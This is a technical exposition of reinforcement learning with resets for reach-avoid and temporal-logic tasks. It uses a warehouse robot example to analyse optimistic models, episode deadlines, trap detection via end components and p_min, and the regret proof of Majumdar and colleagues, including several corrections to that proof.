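Suppose the robot has a third action, *wait*, which always leaves it at Start. After a million waits, the confidence margin still allows a 1.2% probability that the next one will take the robot straight to Dock, so in the model a robot that keeps waiting is certain to succeed. If the learner already knows the ledge well, its optimistic estimate for *ledge* is close to 0.875, so it chooses to wait. The expected wait in the model is over 80 steps and grows roughly with the square root of the number of waits so far, which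 is much faster than a logarithm. The real robot never leaves Start, and each episode adds 0.875 to the regret.

The learner could avoid this by using p_min when it builds the model, as well as in the test that tells it when to stop computing the policy. If it rejected every MDP with a non-zero transition probability below p_min, which is 0.1 in the warehouse, it would rule out the jump to Dock after about 11,000 waits. The reasoning about paths would then apply to the optimistic model too, and the logarithmic bound would follow.

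### Deadlines fixed in advance

A single deadline chosen before learning starts is simpler, and many methods use one. But if the learner also plans for that deadline, it may choose a more dangerous route. Suppose an episode may last 20 steps and the robot has two routes. The short route takes 5 steps and succeeds with probability 0.6, and the long one takes 30 steps and succeeds with probability 0.9. Failure on either route ends in a trap. A learner that maximises the probability of success within 20 steps gives the long route a value of 0 and takes the short one.

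It loses 0.3 in every episode, or 3,000 over 10,000 episodes. More data cannot help, since a learner with perfect knowledge of the building would make the same choice. Tarbouriech and colleagues give this bias as a reason not to treat shortest-path problems as fixed-length ones. The best policy for H steps approaches the best policy overall as H grows, but for any finite H the learner may settle on a worse one and incur linear regret.

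Majumdar and colleagues avoid the bias by planning without a time limit. Their learner compares 0.6 with 0.9, chooses the long route, and then works out how much time that route needs. If failures happen at the end of the route and a reset takes one step, the deadline is 31 steps in episode 100 and 62 in episode 10,000.

A fixed deadline does little harm if it is long enough for the best policy, but somebody has to know how long that is. In AdaGoal, the multi-goal algorithm of Tarbouriech and colleagues that the previous section described, the user supplies this knowledge by choosing the range L and the permitted error ε. The algorithm sets

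H = 5(L + 2) · log₂(10(L + 2)/ε), rounded up,

which gives the 614 steps mentioned earlier for L = 10 and ε = 0.1.

The reasoning behind this formula is simpler than the moment argument. From any state, the learner can reset in one step and then needs at most L + ε steps on average, so with ε at most 1, the expected time to the goal is at most L + 2. By Markov's inequality, the best policy fails to reach the goal within 2(L + 2) steps with probability at most one half. If the episode is divided into blocks of that length, this bound halves with each block. For L = 10 and ε = 0.1, a block has 24 steps, and the proof needs a failure probability of at most ε/(10(L + 2)), or 1 in 1,200, which takes eleven blocks, or 264 steps. The formula allows more steps than this because it uses rougher estimates to keep the algebra simple and has to cover the learned policy as well as the best one.

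The block argument also works for the adaptive rule. If a policy takes 10 steps on average to reach the target from any state, the probability that it has not reached it after 20 steps is at most one half. Each further block of 20 steps at least halves that probability, so after seven blocks, or 140 steps, it is below 0.01. The moment argument gives almost the same limit, 145 steps.

AdaGoal's final policy reaches the goal eventually because it resets and starts again after every miss. Let V be the expected number of steps in one run, counting at most H, and q the probability that a run misses the goal. The expected total time E then satisfies

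E = V + q · (1 + E), so E = V + q(1 + V)/(1 − q).

Tarbouriech and colleagues show that q is at most 2ε/(9L) for the policies AdaGoal returns, or 1 in 450 in the example. With V at about 10, the repeated runs add less than 0.03 steps to the average. The fixed deadline introduces a bias here too, but the user's choice of L keeps the bias within the permitted error.

Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Regret for Stochastic Shortest Path*, use a fixed horizon without any reset. They divide each episode into intervals of H steps. If the learner has not reached the goal at the end of an interval, the next one begins in its current state. They set

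H = 8 · T* · log(8K),

where T* is a known upper bound on the best policy's expected time to the goal from any state. The best policy then misses the goal in an interval with probability at most 1/(8K). For T* = 10 and K = 10,000, H is about 903 steps.

Even with a long interval, a planner that looks only H steps ahead may minimize its cost by never reaching the goal. Suppose standing still costs 0.001 per step and the trip to the goal costs 1 in total. Standing still for 903 steps costs about 0.9, so the planner would stay put in every interval. Cohen and colleagues therefore add a cost of 8B* at the end of each interval in which the learner misses the goal, where B* is an upper bound on the best policy's expected cost from any state. With B* = 1, standing still now costs about 8.9. The added cost exists only in the planning problem, and it also covers the best policy's remaining cost from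 the state where the interval ended.

If T* is too low, the guarantee still holds, but only relative to policies whose expected time to the goal is within T*, provided that one exists. In the example with two routes, the comparison would leave out the long route. The method also requires a policy that reaches the goal with certainty from every state. The warehouse has no such policy, so T* would be infinite.

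Tarbouriech and colleagues also point out that the bound of Cohen and colleagues limits the total cost during learning but does not provide a single policy with a proven expected time. AdaGoal can provide such a policy because the reset lets it start over after a miss.

The next table compares the deadlines for a policy that takes 10 steps on average. The first two rows assume a success probability of 0.1 per step and an accurate model.

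| Method | Deadline in steps | Supplied in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majumdar and colleagues, episode 10,000 | 44 | every trap, p_min |
| UC-SSP, episode 10,000 | 45 | range of costs |
| AdaGoal, ε = 0.1 | 614 | L = 10 |
| Cohen and colleagues, K = 10,000 | about 903 | T* = 10 and K |

A late deadline adds no steps to an episode that reaches the goal after ten, except in AdaGoal, which always uses all H steps during training. The deadline matters when a policy fails. A robot circling between two shelves continues for 44 steps under the adaptive rule, and about 903 under the rule of Cohen and colleagues, before the learner can give it a new policy. In the regret bound of Cohen and colleagues, the horizon affects the leading term only through a logarithm, whereas the bound for UC-SSP grows with the square root of its horizon.

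## Recognising the states that should trigger a reset

A designer can flag unsafe states, such as the pedestrian walkway, before the robot moves. Closet is harder to flag because nobody can directly observe that no transition leads out of it. The learner has to infer this from the graph of the MDP, which has an arrow from s to s′ for action a whenever T(s′ | s, a) is above zero. Any nonzero probability counts, because a door that opens once in a thousand tries will eventually let out a robot that keeps trying.

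### End components

Suppose the warehouse also has two aisles, A and B. A third action at Start, *detour*, takes the robot to aisle A. In either aisle, *drive* takes it to the other one. In aisle B it can also *turn off*, which leads to Dock with probability 0.9 and to Pit with probability 0.1.

A robot that only drives will go back and forth between the two aisles forever. The aisles, with *drive* as the only permitted action, form an end component. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) defines an end component as a set of states with certain permitted actions in each. These actions never lead out of the set, and they can take the learner from any state in it to any other. An end component is maximal if no larger one contains it. Dock, Pit and Closet are maximal end components of one state each. Start belongs to none, because each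 of its actions can take the robot somewhere from which it cannot return.

With probability 1, the states and actions that an endless run repeats infinitely often form an end component. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, use this fact to shrink each maximal end component to a single state, where the learner either stays for ever or takes an action that leads out. The learner can leave the aisles by turning off in aisle B, but no action leads out of Closet, so of the two, only Closet is a trap.

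### Turning a temporal-logic task into a reach-avoid task

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a task as a condition on an infinite sequence of observations, one per step. Besides "and" and "not", it has operators for time, such as "next", "until", "eventually" and "always". The reach-avoid task in the warehouse is "not Pit until Dock". LTL can also describe tasks that never end, such as a robot having to visit a charger and a loading bay again and again without ever entering the walkway.

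To judge such a task step by step, Majumdar and colleagues translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. This is a finite set of stages with a rule for moving between them according to what the robot encounters. For the charging task, four stages are enough:

| Current stage | Where the robot is | Next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charger next | charger | Bay next |
| Bay next | loading bay | Round done |
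| Round done | anywhere but the walkway | Charger next |
| Any | walkway | Failed |

In all other cases the stage stays the same, and Failed is permanent. A Rabin automaton also has a list of pairs (J, K), where J and K are sets of stages. A run satisfies the task if, for at least one pair, it visits J only finitely often and K infinitely often. This task needs only one pair, with Failed in J and Round done in K.

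A building with 50 places then has 200 states in the combined MDP of places and stages. Suppose the charger and the bay lie beyond the ledge, and the robot can drive safely between them once it is across. The places beyond the ledge, paired with the first three stages, then form an end component that contains Round done but not Failed. Majumdar and colleagues call such a component accepting and treat its states as goals. Once the robot has crossed the ledge, it can choose at random among the permitted actions and will, with probability 1, visit every state of the component infinitely often, so the endless task reduces to reaching the component.

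No path leads from the stage Failed to an accepting component, so the learner flags every combined state that includes Failed. Touching the walkway therefore triggers a reset, which returns both the robot and the automaton to their initial states.

The algorithm flags every state in every non-accepting maximal end component, and it wrongly includes the aisles. Majumdar and colleagues define a maximal end component as one that no policy can leave, which would exclude the aisles. But their algorithm finds the components with a textbook procedure that follows the ordinary definition, so it returns the aisles as a component without a goal. A learner built this way would reset the robot as soon as it entered aisle A. It would never complete the detour, which succeeds with probability 0.9, and would end up using the ledge, which succeeds with probability 0.875. Its regret would reach 250 over 10,000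 episodes and keep growing linearly.

The remedy is to flag only the states from which the graph has no path to an accepting component. These are the states that a backward search from those components does not reach. They include states that belong to no end component but lead only to traps, such as a chute into Closet.

Their test for accepting components is also too strict, because it rejects any maximal component that contains a state from any J. Suppose a robot's task is "eventually park at the bay and stay there", and the robot can also drive from the bay to the charger and back. The maximal component includes the charger, which belongs to J because the robot is not parked there, so the test rejects the component even though the robot can satisfy the task by staying parked at the bay. A correct test takes one pair at a time, deletes the states in J, and then looks for end components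 in what remains that contain a state from K.

### Why the learner needs p_min

The designer knows the automaton, so the learner only has to find the graph of the building. Observing a transition once shows that it exists, but to conclude that a transition does not exist, the learner has to know the lowest probability a real one could have.

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show what goes wrong without this knowledge. Their example amounts to a robot in a hall with two buttons, which could be in either of two buildings. In one building, each press of the left button takes the robot to the goal with probability p, and each press of the right button takes it into a trap with probability p. In the other building, the buttons are swapped. Otherwise a press does nothing, so until the robot reaches the goal or the trap,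 it can only guess which button leads to the goal.

If p is one in a million, 100,000 presses leave a 90% chance that the robot has seen nothing. Yang and colleagues prove that a learner which must succeed in both buildings with probability at least 1 − δ needs at least

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples, or about 1.6 million for δ = 0.1. As p approaches zero, this number grows without limit. Resets do not help, though Yang and colleagues allow their learner to return to its initial state. In Heaven or Hell the first mistake was final. Here a mistake would be welcome, since it would reveal which button is which, but it may take arbitrarily long to happen.

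They conclude that LTL is not PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") in general. A task is PAC-learnable if a learner can find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy within ε of the best one, using a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. The only PAC-learnable LTL tasks are those decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "stay off the walkway for the next 100 steps", which excludes even "eventually reach the goal".

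Knowing the lower bound p_min removes the obstacle because it rules out buildings in which p is smaller. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider knowing the bound a light assumption in many applications. In chemistry, for instance, bounds on reaction rates are usually known, and if a system is described in a modelling language, one can read the bound off the description. The assumption is harder to justify for a robot, whose rarest transition nobody may have seen yet.

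Other knowledge can sometimes replace p_min. Wagner and colleagues study learners that can sample any action in any state. For a pure reachability task, such a learner needs about B/ε² samples of each action in each state. B bounds the expected time any policy takes to settle into the states it will keep visiting. In the hall with two buttons, that time is 1/p, so a limit on B also excludes very small values of p.

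For tasks that require endless repetition, B is not enough. For example, a robot that has to keep returning to its charger might be in a side room from which each attempt to get back succeeds with probability β. The robot will charge infinitely often if β is one in a million, but never again if β is zero. B can be two steps in either case, because the robot settles into its long-run behaviour almost at once. Wagner and colleagues prove that such tasks require on the order of 1/p additional samples, where p is a lower bound on the transition probabilities inside end components.

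### Learning the graph

Majumdar and colleagues learn the graph before the main algorithm's episodes begin. For each state s, the learner first looks for a policy that reaches s from the initial state with positive probability. The method comes from ω-PAC, an algorithm that Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi published in 2024. ω-PAC treats a state as an extra target until it has tried every action there enough times, which leads the learner to the parts of the building it knows least.

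The learner then uses this policy to travel to s and try one action there, and repeats the trip until it has tried every action in s at least n* times. If it has never seen a transition from s to s′ under an action by then, it leaves that arrow out of the graph. The number n* is the smallest n for which

ψ(n) = √(ζ(n)/2) + (7/3) · ζ(n) ≤ p_min, with ζ(n) = log(8 · n² · S² · A · p_min / δ) / (n − 1).

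The function ψ bounds the difference between an observed frequency and the true probability. If the frequency is zero and the bound is no larger than p_min, the true probability must be zero.

For the original warehouse, with four states, two actions, p_min = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, n* is about 1,870. Majumdar and colleagues take the formula from Voloshin and colleagues, whose version has no factor p_min inside the logarithm and would give an n* of about 2,100.

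Either number is far higher than necessary. A transition with probability 0.1 or more stays unseen in n tries with probability at most 0.9ⁿ. The warehouse has 4 · 2 · 4 = 32 conceivable transitions, so the chance of missing any real one is at most 32 · 0.9ⁿ, which falls below δ/2 = 0.05 at n = 62. The formula for n* requires so many more samples because ψ covers frequencies near one half, where random variation is largest. So n* grows like 1/p_min², whereas Voloshin and colleagues need only about 1/p_min samples to verify the graph. Even that was more than their learner needed in a small Pacman game, where the theory required about 350 samples of each action in each state just to find the accepting components, but the learner had a good policy after 11.

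A run that ends in a trap will never reach s, so the learner stops each run after L steps, where L = S · log(δ/6) / log(1 − p_min^S) is the quantity Λ from the bound on deadlines. With probability at least 1 − δ/6, a run of this length has visited every state of some end component, so a robot that has not found s by then is probably stuck somewhere else. In the warehouse, L is about 164,000 steps. The learner cannot reset earlier when it enters an unknown trap, because the runs are meant to find the traps. Because s ranges over all states, the learner also drives the robot into Pit on purpose and tries every action there.

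The cost of the first step dwarfs everything else. Majumdar and colleagues describe the algorithm as polynomial, but their Theorem A.2 divides by powers of p_min^S, which is exponential in the number of states. For the four-state warehouse, the theorem allows about 1.5 × 10²³ steps to find the policies, or some five billion years at a million steps per second. (Another term of the bound, the number of trips needed to collect n* samples, uses the probability of exactly n* successful trips. That probability never reaches 1% here, while the formula asks for more than 98%. It should be the probability of at least n*.)

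The bound has to cover every MDP with four states, including ones where the robot reaches the last state only once in thousands of trips. In this warehouse, every state is one step from Start. If the robot can reset after each test, trying two actions 62 times in each of four states takes 496 steps, plus some travel. The learner also has to do this only once per building, because a new task changes the automaton but not the floor plan. Majumdar and colleagues give this as their reason for assuming a known graph in their experiments, so those experiments do not test the graph-learning algorithm. The regret R(K) also excludes the steps that algorithm takes.

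### What happens if a trap is missing from the list

The regret proof assumes a complete list, and Majumdar and colleagues do not analyse an incomplete one. The following derivation, which is not in their paper, applies their value iteration and deadline rule to the original warehouse, with Pit on the list and Closet left off.

Suppose the robot has tried an action n times in Closet and has never left, so the observed frequency of staying is 1. The optimistic model may still differ from the observed frequencies by a confidence radius that shrinks roughly like 1/√n. The procedure that builds the model adds half this radius, b, to the probability of the most valuable next state, Dock, and subtracts the same amount from the least valuable ones. In the model, each step in Closet therefore leads to Dock with small probability b, even though the real probability is zero.

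Value iteration then gives Closet an estimated success probability of 1 − (1 − b)^l after l rounds, which approaches 1 for any positive b. The computation stops when a round changes every value by less than the smaller of 1/(2t) and p_min^S, where t is the current time step. The estimate for Closet is then within 1/(2tb) of 1. Since b shrinks only like 1/√n and n is at most t, this gap tends to zero, and more evidence that the room has no exit does not lower the estimate. After a million steps in Closet, b is about 0.012 and the estimate is above 0.9999.

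Any route that leads into Closet now looks safe. The corridor policy has a true success probability of 0.75, but in the model the robot can only reach Dock or wait in Closet until it does, so the estimate is close to 1. The estimate for the ledge policy also starts near 1 and stays there while the confidence margin is wide enough to cancel the observed falls into Pit. After about 10,000 tries of *ledge*, the margin is too narrow, and the estimate starts to fall towards 0.875. From then on the learner chooses the corridor, and more data does not change that. Each episode adds 0.125 to the regret, which therefore grows linearly. A door that always led into Closet would also have an estimate close to 1, and choosing it would add 0.875 to the regret each time.

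Closet also determines the deadline. In the model, the robot is still there after n further steps with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, which has to fall to 0.01 in episode 10,000:

| Earlier tries of the action in Closet | Chance b of a jump to Dock in the model | Deadline in steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 43 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 130 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 387 |

The corridor policy would have a deadline of 16 steps if Closet were on the list. When Closet is left off, the robot ends up there in about one corridor episode in four and stays until the deadline. This adds data, which makes b smaller and the next deadline longer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the deadline grows like √n, and n grows by a fixed fraction of the deadline per episode. So n grows like k² and the deadline like k, which is fast enough to make the regret bound linear in K too.

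Using p_min in the model would help here, as it does with the *wait* action. Once the model ruled out the jump to Dock, the estimate for Closet would drop to 0 and the robot would return to the ledge. The learner would also have to add Closet to the list then, because a room with no exit in the model has no finite deadline.

Ashok and colleagues build this kind of detection into the learning. Their algorithm keeps an upper estimate of each state's success probability, starting at 1. In an end component these estimates can stay too high indefinitely, because each state's estimate is computed from those of its neighbours in the component. The algorithm therefore searches its data for end components and lowers their estimates to the value of the best exit, or to 0 if there is none. It needs p_min but no separate stage for learning the graph. On realistic benchmarks it often gave reasonably precise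 results within minutes, whereas an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee could take longer than the age of the universe for a system with 12 states.

### Asking a person

Someone who can see the closet door knows at once that the robot is stuck. If a person has to carry out the reset anyway, they can also label the states the robot has visited. *When to Ask for Help* describes a way to get these labels with few questions. It calls a state reversible if the robot could still return from it to where it started.

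A learner can use binary search to find which states in a run were reversible, instead of asking a person about all T steps, because the label changes at most once. If the robot could get back from a late state, it could also get back from every earlier one, since it could first go on to the late state. It follows that every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible. Suppose a robot gets stuck at step 11 of 16. The learner asks about step 8 (reversible), step 12 (irreversible), step 10 (reversible) and step 11 (irreversible), and these four answers are enough to label all 16 states.

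The number of questions grows with the logarithm of the run's length in steps, T, from about 9 questions for 500 steps to about 17 for 100,000. In a simulated maze with 500-step episodes, 3,260 answers were enough to label 200,000 visited states.

Binary search works for traps but not for unsafe states in general. A robot can drive across the walkway and off again, so a question about the middle of the run may miss the violation. Reversibility is also not the property Majumdar and colleagues need, because the robot cannot return from Dock to Start by itself, so Dock would count as irreversible although it is the goal. *When to Ask for Help* avoids this problem by assuming that the best policy stays among reversible states. In the warehouse, the person should answer whether the robot could still reach Dock. Binary search works for this question, because a robot that can reach Dock from one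 state in the run could also have reached it from any earlier state.

For a building with a modest number of rooms, this way of completing the list takes by far the least effort. The robot has to enter Closet once, and after a few answers the learner can flag it permanently. This method doesn't need p_min, but somebody has to know the building well enough to answer correctly.

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) use no labels in *There Is No Turning Back*. They train a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. If the network almost always predicts the order with high confidence, the step between them is probably hard to undo. They prove that their estimate of reversibility is at least half the true probability of returning under the current policy, so a very low estimate is reliable evidence that this policy rarely returns. It is weaker evidence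 of a trap, because a robot that always passes the charger before the bay out of habit, or one that reaches Dock and stays there, produces the same one-way pattern as a robot that falls into a pit.

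## An algorithm with both mechanisms and its regret proof

The learner of Majumdar and colleagues knows the states, the actions, the goal states and the flagged states from the beginning. It learns the transition probabilities as it goes, and repeats the same loop in every episode:

1. For each state and action, compute how often each next state has followed.
2. Collect all MDPs whose probabilities are close enough to these frequencies.
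3. Find the most favourable of these MDPs and the policy with the highest success probability in it.
4. Add the reset to this model and compute the deadline H_k.
5. Follow the policy from the initial state until it reaches the goal or has taken H_k steps, and reset whenever it enters a flagged state.
6. Add the new transitions to the data.

The loop modifies UC-SSP, the shortest-path algorithm that the deadline rule comes from. The learner maximises success probability instead of minimising cost as UC-SSP does, and the reset replaces UC-SSP's second phase.

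Tarbouriech and colleagues also describe a variant of UC-SSP for environments with traps. In it, the learner can return to the start from any state at a cost of J, a known upper bound on the best expected cost. Majumdar and colleagues decided against such a cost because the regret would then measure cost, not success probability. The best policy would also depend on J, just as the choice between the one-step shortcut and the five-step route depended on the length of a reset. A designer would therefore need a rough idea of the success probabilities to set J high enough.

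### Choosing the optimistic model

Suppose the learner has tried action a in state s a total of N times. A set of transition probabilities is plausible if its total absolute difference from the observed frequencies is at most

β(s, a) = √(8 · S · log(2AN/δ) / N),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and δ the permitted failure probability. For an untried action, the formula uses N = 1. The radius is then larger than 2, the greatest possible difference between two distributions, so every distribution is plausible.

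Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ/3, the true probabilities stay within this radius for every state and action, however long the learner runs. The radius includes the factor S because it has to cover errors in any of about 2^S combinations of next states. The logarithm includes N because the guarantee has to hold after every number of tries.

To find the most favourable plausible probabilities for one action, the learner ranks the next states by their current estimated values. It adds β/2 to the probability of the best state, then subtracts the same amount from the others, starting with the worst. The amount is β/2 rather than β because moving a probability b from one state to another changes two entries by b each. Majumdar and colleagues call the whole computation extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration finds the best action in each round, and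 the extended version also finds the most favourable plausible probabilities for each action.

The next table shows the result for *ledge* in the warehouse when δ = 0.1 and the observed frequencies equal the true probabilities, which are 0.7 for Dock, 0.2 for Start and 0.1 for Pit.

| Tries of *ledge* | β/2 | Dock | Start | Pit | Estimated success of the ledge policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
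| 1,000 | 0.291 | 0.991 | 0.009 | 0 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.102 | 0.802 | 0.198 | 0 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 | 0.735 | 0.200 | 0.065 | 0.919 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.712 | 0.200 | 0.088 | 0.890 |

After 10,000 tries, the robot has fallen into the pit about a thousand times, and the optimistic model still contains no falls. The estimate then approaches the true value of 0.875 from above.

### The regret bound

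Theorem 4.2 of Majumdar and colleagues bounds the regret R(K), measured in success probability, after K episodes. It needs the following conditions:

- The MDP has finitely many states and actions, and its probabilities do not change.
- Some policy reaches the goal from the initial state with positive probability.
- The learner knows p_min, the lower bound on non-zero transition probabilities.
- The learner knows the graph, or has learned it beforehand, so that its flagged list contains every trap.
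- A reset takes one step, always works and adds nothing to the regret.

Let α_K be the longest deadline in the first K episodes. If we combine similar terms and round up the constants inside the logarithms, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

R(K) ≤ 8S · √(8AKα_K · log(2AKα_K/δ))
  + 4 · √(2Kα_K · log(6(Kα_K)²/δ))
  + √(2Kα_K · log(6/δ))
  + α_K · (1 + log(Kα_K))/2
  + 2√K.

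The first line dominates and is S√(AKα_K), ignoring the logarithm and the constant of about 22.6. The theorem also bounds α_K logarithmically in terms of Λ, so the whole regret bound grows like √K apart from logarithms.

For a general temporal-logic task, S is the number of combined states, and the learner keeps separate counts for each. The charging task, with four stages in a building with 50 places, has 200 combined states. Keeping separate counts wastes data, because whether the wheels slip at the ledge does not depend on whether the robot has already visited the charger, and the designer knows how the stages change. A learner that pooled its counts over the four stages would have to estimate transitions for only 50 places. The first line of the bound would then be a quarter as large, apart from the change in α_K and the logarithms.

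### Episodes that reach the goal

The proof divides the episodes into slow ones, which miss their deadline, and fast ones, which reach the goal in time. In a slow episode, the regret v* − v_k is at most 1 because both values are probabilities, so the proof counts it as 1. This bound is loose, since a robot that follows the best policy but happens to run late has no regret.

A fast episode consists of one or more attempts, of which the last reaches the goal and the others end in flagged states. Each attempt scores 1 or 0 accordingly. If there are I attempts, v* − v_k is at most I times itself, so the regret of the episode is at most the sum, over its attempts, of

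(v* − score) + (score − v_k).

Lemma 4.5 bounds the total of the first bracket, and Lemma 4.6 bounds the total of the second. The proof links the two brackets through the score because every attempt produces one, whereas the learner never observes v* or v_k.

For the first bracket, the proof replaces v* with the success probability in the optimistic model and tracks this estimate through the attempt. Suppose the robot has tried *ledge* a million times. The estimate is 0.890 at Start, where the robot begins, and stays at 0.890 if the robot slips. It rises to 1 if the robot reaches Dock and drops to 0 if the robot falls into Pit, so at the end of the attempt it equals the score.

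If the model were right, these changes would average zero. Under the true probabilities, the estimate falls by about 0.012 per try on average, because the robot moves to Dock with probability 0.712 in the model and 0.7 in reality. The robot tries *ledge* 1/0.8 = 1.25 times per attempt on average, so the average fall per attempt is about 0.015, and any deviation from that average is due to chance. This average fall equals the difference between the estimate of 0.890 and the true value of 0.875.

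The proof uses the same argument for every policy. The optimistic and true probabilities both lie within β of the observed frequencies, so they differ from each other by at most 2β, and the average estimate can fall by at most that much in one step. In the example, 2β is about 0.047, four times the actual error.

The radius β shrinks roughly like 1/√N. Adding up 1/√n from n = 1 to N gives less than 2√N, so 10,000 tries of the same action contribute less than 200, not 10,000. The sum over all states and actions is largest if the learner spreads its steps evenly among them, in which case it is at most 2√(SAT), where T is the total number of steps. Multiplying by the factor √(8S · log(…)) in the radius and by 2 gives

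4S · √(8AT · log(2AT/δ)).

The deadline ensures that K episodes contain at most Kα_K steps, so the proof can replace T with Kα_K. Without a deadline, a single policy that never reached the goal could make T infinite.

The proof uses the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality to bound the part due to chance. If n random differences each lie between −1 and 1, and each averages zero given everything that happened before it, then their sum exceeds √(2n · log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. For 10,000 differences and δ = 0.1, this limit is only about 215, because positive and negative differences mostly cancel. The second and third lines of the theorem come from limits of this type.

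### Episodes that miss the deadline

Lemma 4.7 bounds the number of slow episodes, F_K, by

2√K + 2√(2Kα_K · log(3(Kα_K)²/δ)) + 4S√(8AKα_K · log(2AKα_K/δ)).

The argument resembles the one for fast episodes, but it tracks the probability of missing the deadline instead of the probability of success. At each step, the model with resets gives the probability that the robot will not reach the goal in the remaining steps. At the start of episode k, this probability is at most 1/√k by the choice of H_k. At the end, it is 1 if the robot has missed the deadline and 0 otherwise. The number of misses can therefore exceed the sum of the 1/√k only through estimation errors and chance. That sum is below 2√K, and the other two terms bound how much estimation errors and chance can add.

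The last term of F_K is as large as the estimation term for fast episodes, so half of the leading term in the theorem comes from counting each missed deadline as a loss of 1.

One inequality in this proof is wrong as written. In Lemma 4.7, an episode is slow if the robot has not reached the goal after H_k − 1 steps, so the proof must show that this has probability at most 1/√k under the model. It bounds the probability by the largest row sum of Q^(H_k − 1), where Q contains the one-step probabilities between non-goal states. But H_k is the smallest n > 1 for which the largest row sum of Q^n is at most 1/√k, so the largest row sum of Q^(H_k − 1) is normally still above 1/√k. UC-SSP avoids this problem because its horizon is one step longer.

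The conclusion is still correct because a reset takes one step. After H_k steps from Pit, the robot has taken H_k − 1 steps from Start, so the Pit row of the higher power gives exactly the probability that the proof needs. The rule keeps that row at or below 1/√k. With the true probabilities, the ledge policy has a deadline of 7 steps in episode 10,000, where the threshold is 0.01. After 6 steps, the largest row sum is 0.012, for Pit, while the sum for Start is 0.005.

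The reset also makes the rule workable. If Pit were final, even a rule based only on the Start row would give no deadline for the ledge policy from episode 64 onwards, because 1/√k is then no longer above 0.125. A fixed deadline would not help the proof, because on average at least an eighth of the episodes would still be slow. The regret bound would include K/8 for them, although a learner following the ledge policy has no regret.

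Majumdar and colleagues could also have ended the episode whenever the robot entered a flagged state, because the next episode begins at Start anyway. Each episode would then contain a single attempt and would be slow only if the robot reached neither the goal nor a flagged state in time. The learner could also choose a new policy after each fall. This would shorten the proof but would not save any physical resets, because somebody would still have to bring the robot back.

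### Leaving out the slow episodes

Lemma 4.6 relies on the claim that score − v_k averages zero. This is true for a single attempt, and also for the sum over all attempts in an episode without a deadline. If the robot repeats independent attempts until one succeeds, then by Wald's identity the expected number of successes equals v_k times the expected number of attempts. The robot succeeds exactly once, so it needs 1/v_k attempts on average. The sum is 1 − v_k · I, where I is the number of attempts, so its average is zero.

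The lemma, however, adds up only the fast episodes. An episode is more likely to be fast if its early attempts succeed, so this selection favours good luck. Consider the one-step shortcut with success probability 0.5, a one-step reset and a deadline of 4 steps, which allows two attempts:

| Outcome | Probability | Sum of score − 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal in the first attempt | 0.50 | 0.5 |
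| Goal in the second attempt | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two failures, deadline missed | 0.25 | −1 |

The average is 0.5 · 0.5 − 0.25 · 1 = 0 over all three outcomes, but 0.25/0.75 = 1/3 over the two fast ones. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality does not apply to a sum with a positive average, so the proof of Lemma 4.6 fails here. Lemma 4.5 has the same problem because its chance terms average zero over all steps, but not over the steps of episodes that later turn out to be fast.

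Keeping every episode in the sum repairs both lemmas, by an argument that is not in the paper. If the deadline interrupts an attempt, let its score be the true probability that the robot would still have succeeded from the state it was in. An attempt then has an average score of v_k, even though the deadline may interrupt it. For example, suppose the robot has time for only one try of *ledge*. The attempt scores 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.1. With probability 0.2, the robot is back at Start when time runs out, and the attempt scores 0.875. The average is 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.875 = 0.875, as required.

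With this definition, the bracket score − v_k averages zero over all attempts, so the inequality applies. In the other bracket, the estimate may now differ from the score at the end of an interrupted attempt, but by at most 1, because both lie between 0 and 1. An interruption happens at most once per slow episode and never in a fast one, so interruptions add at most F_K in total. The theorem already contains F_K, so neither bracket needs a new term. The original proof uses this 1 to bound the whole regret of a slow episode, while the repaired proof uses it for the interrupted attempt.

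### Old counts and early stopping

Two smaller steps also need a correction, and neither changes the growth rate.

The proof adds up the radii as if N rose with every try, but the learner updates its model only between episodes, so all the tries within one episode have the same radius. Suppose the robot first discovers a blocked aisle in an episode with a 44-step deadline and pushes against the obstacle 44 times. The proof's sum for these steps is 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√44, or about 12, but the correct sum is 44 because N keeps its starting value throughout the episode. UC-SSP has the same step in its proof. UCRL2, the algorithm for communicating MDPs, avoids the problem by computing a new policy as soon as the number of tries of any action in any state has doubled.

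A deadline limits the effect of freezing the radius. For each state and action, the episodes that start with fewer than α_K earlier tries contain at most 2α_K tries in total, and each try can lower the average estimate by at most 1. In all later episodes the count can at most double, so the frozen radius is at most √2 times the one in the proof, up to a small change in the logarithm. The correction therefore adds at most 2SAα_K to the estimation term in each of Lemmas 4.5 and 4.7 and multiplies the existing term by at most about √2, which raises the constant from 22.6 to about 32.

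The other correction concerns when value iteration stops. The proof replaces v* with the model's estimate and assumes that the estimate is lower than v* by at most a small allowance. This is justified for UC-SSP because the computation starts with a cost of zero in every state and raises it each round, so stopping early leaves the cost too low, which is optimistic. A success probability also starts at zero and rises, so stopping early leaves it too low as well, but a low success probability is pessimistic.

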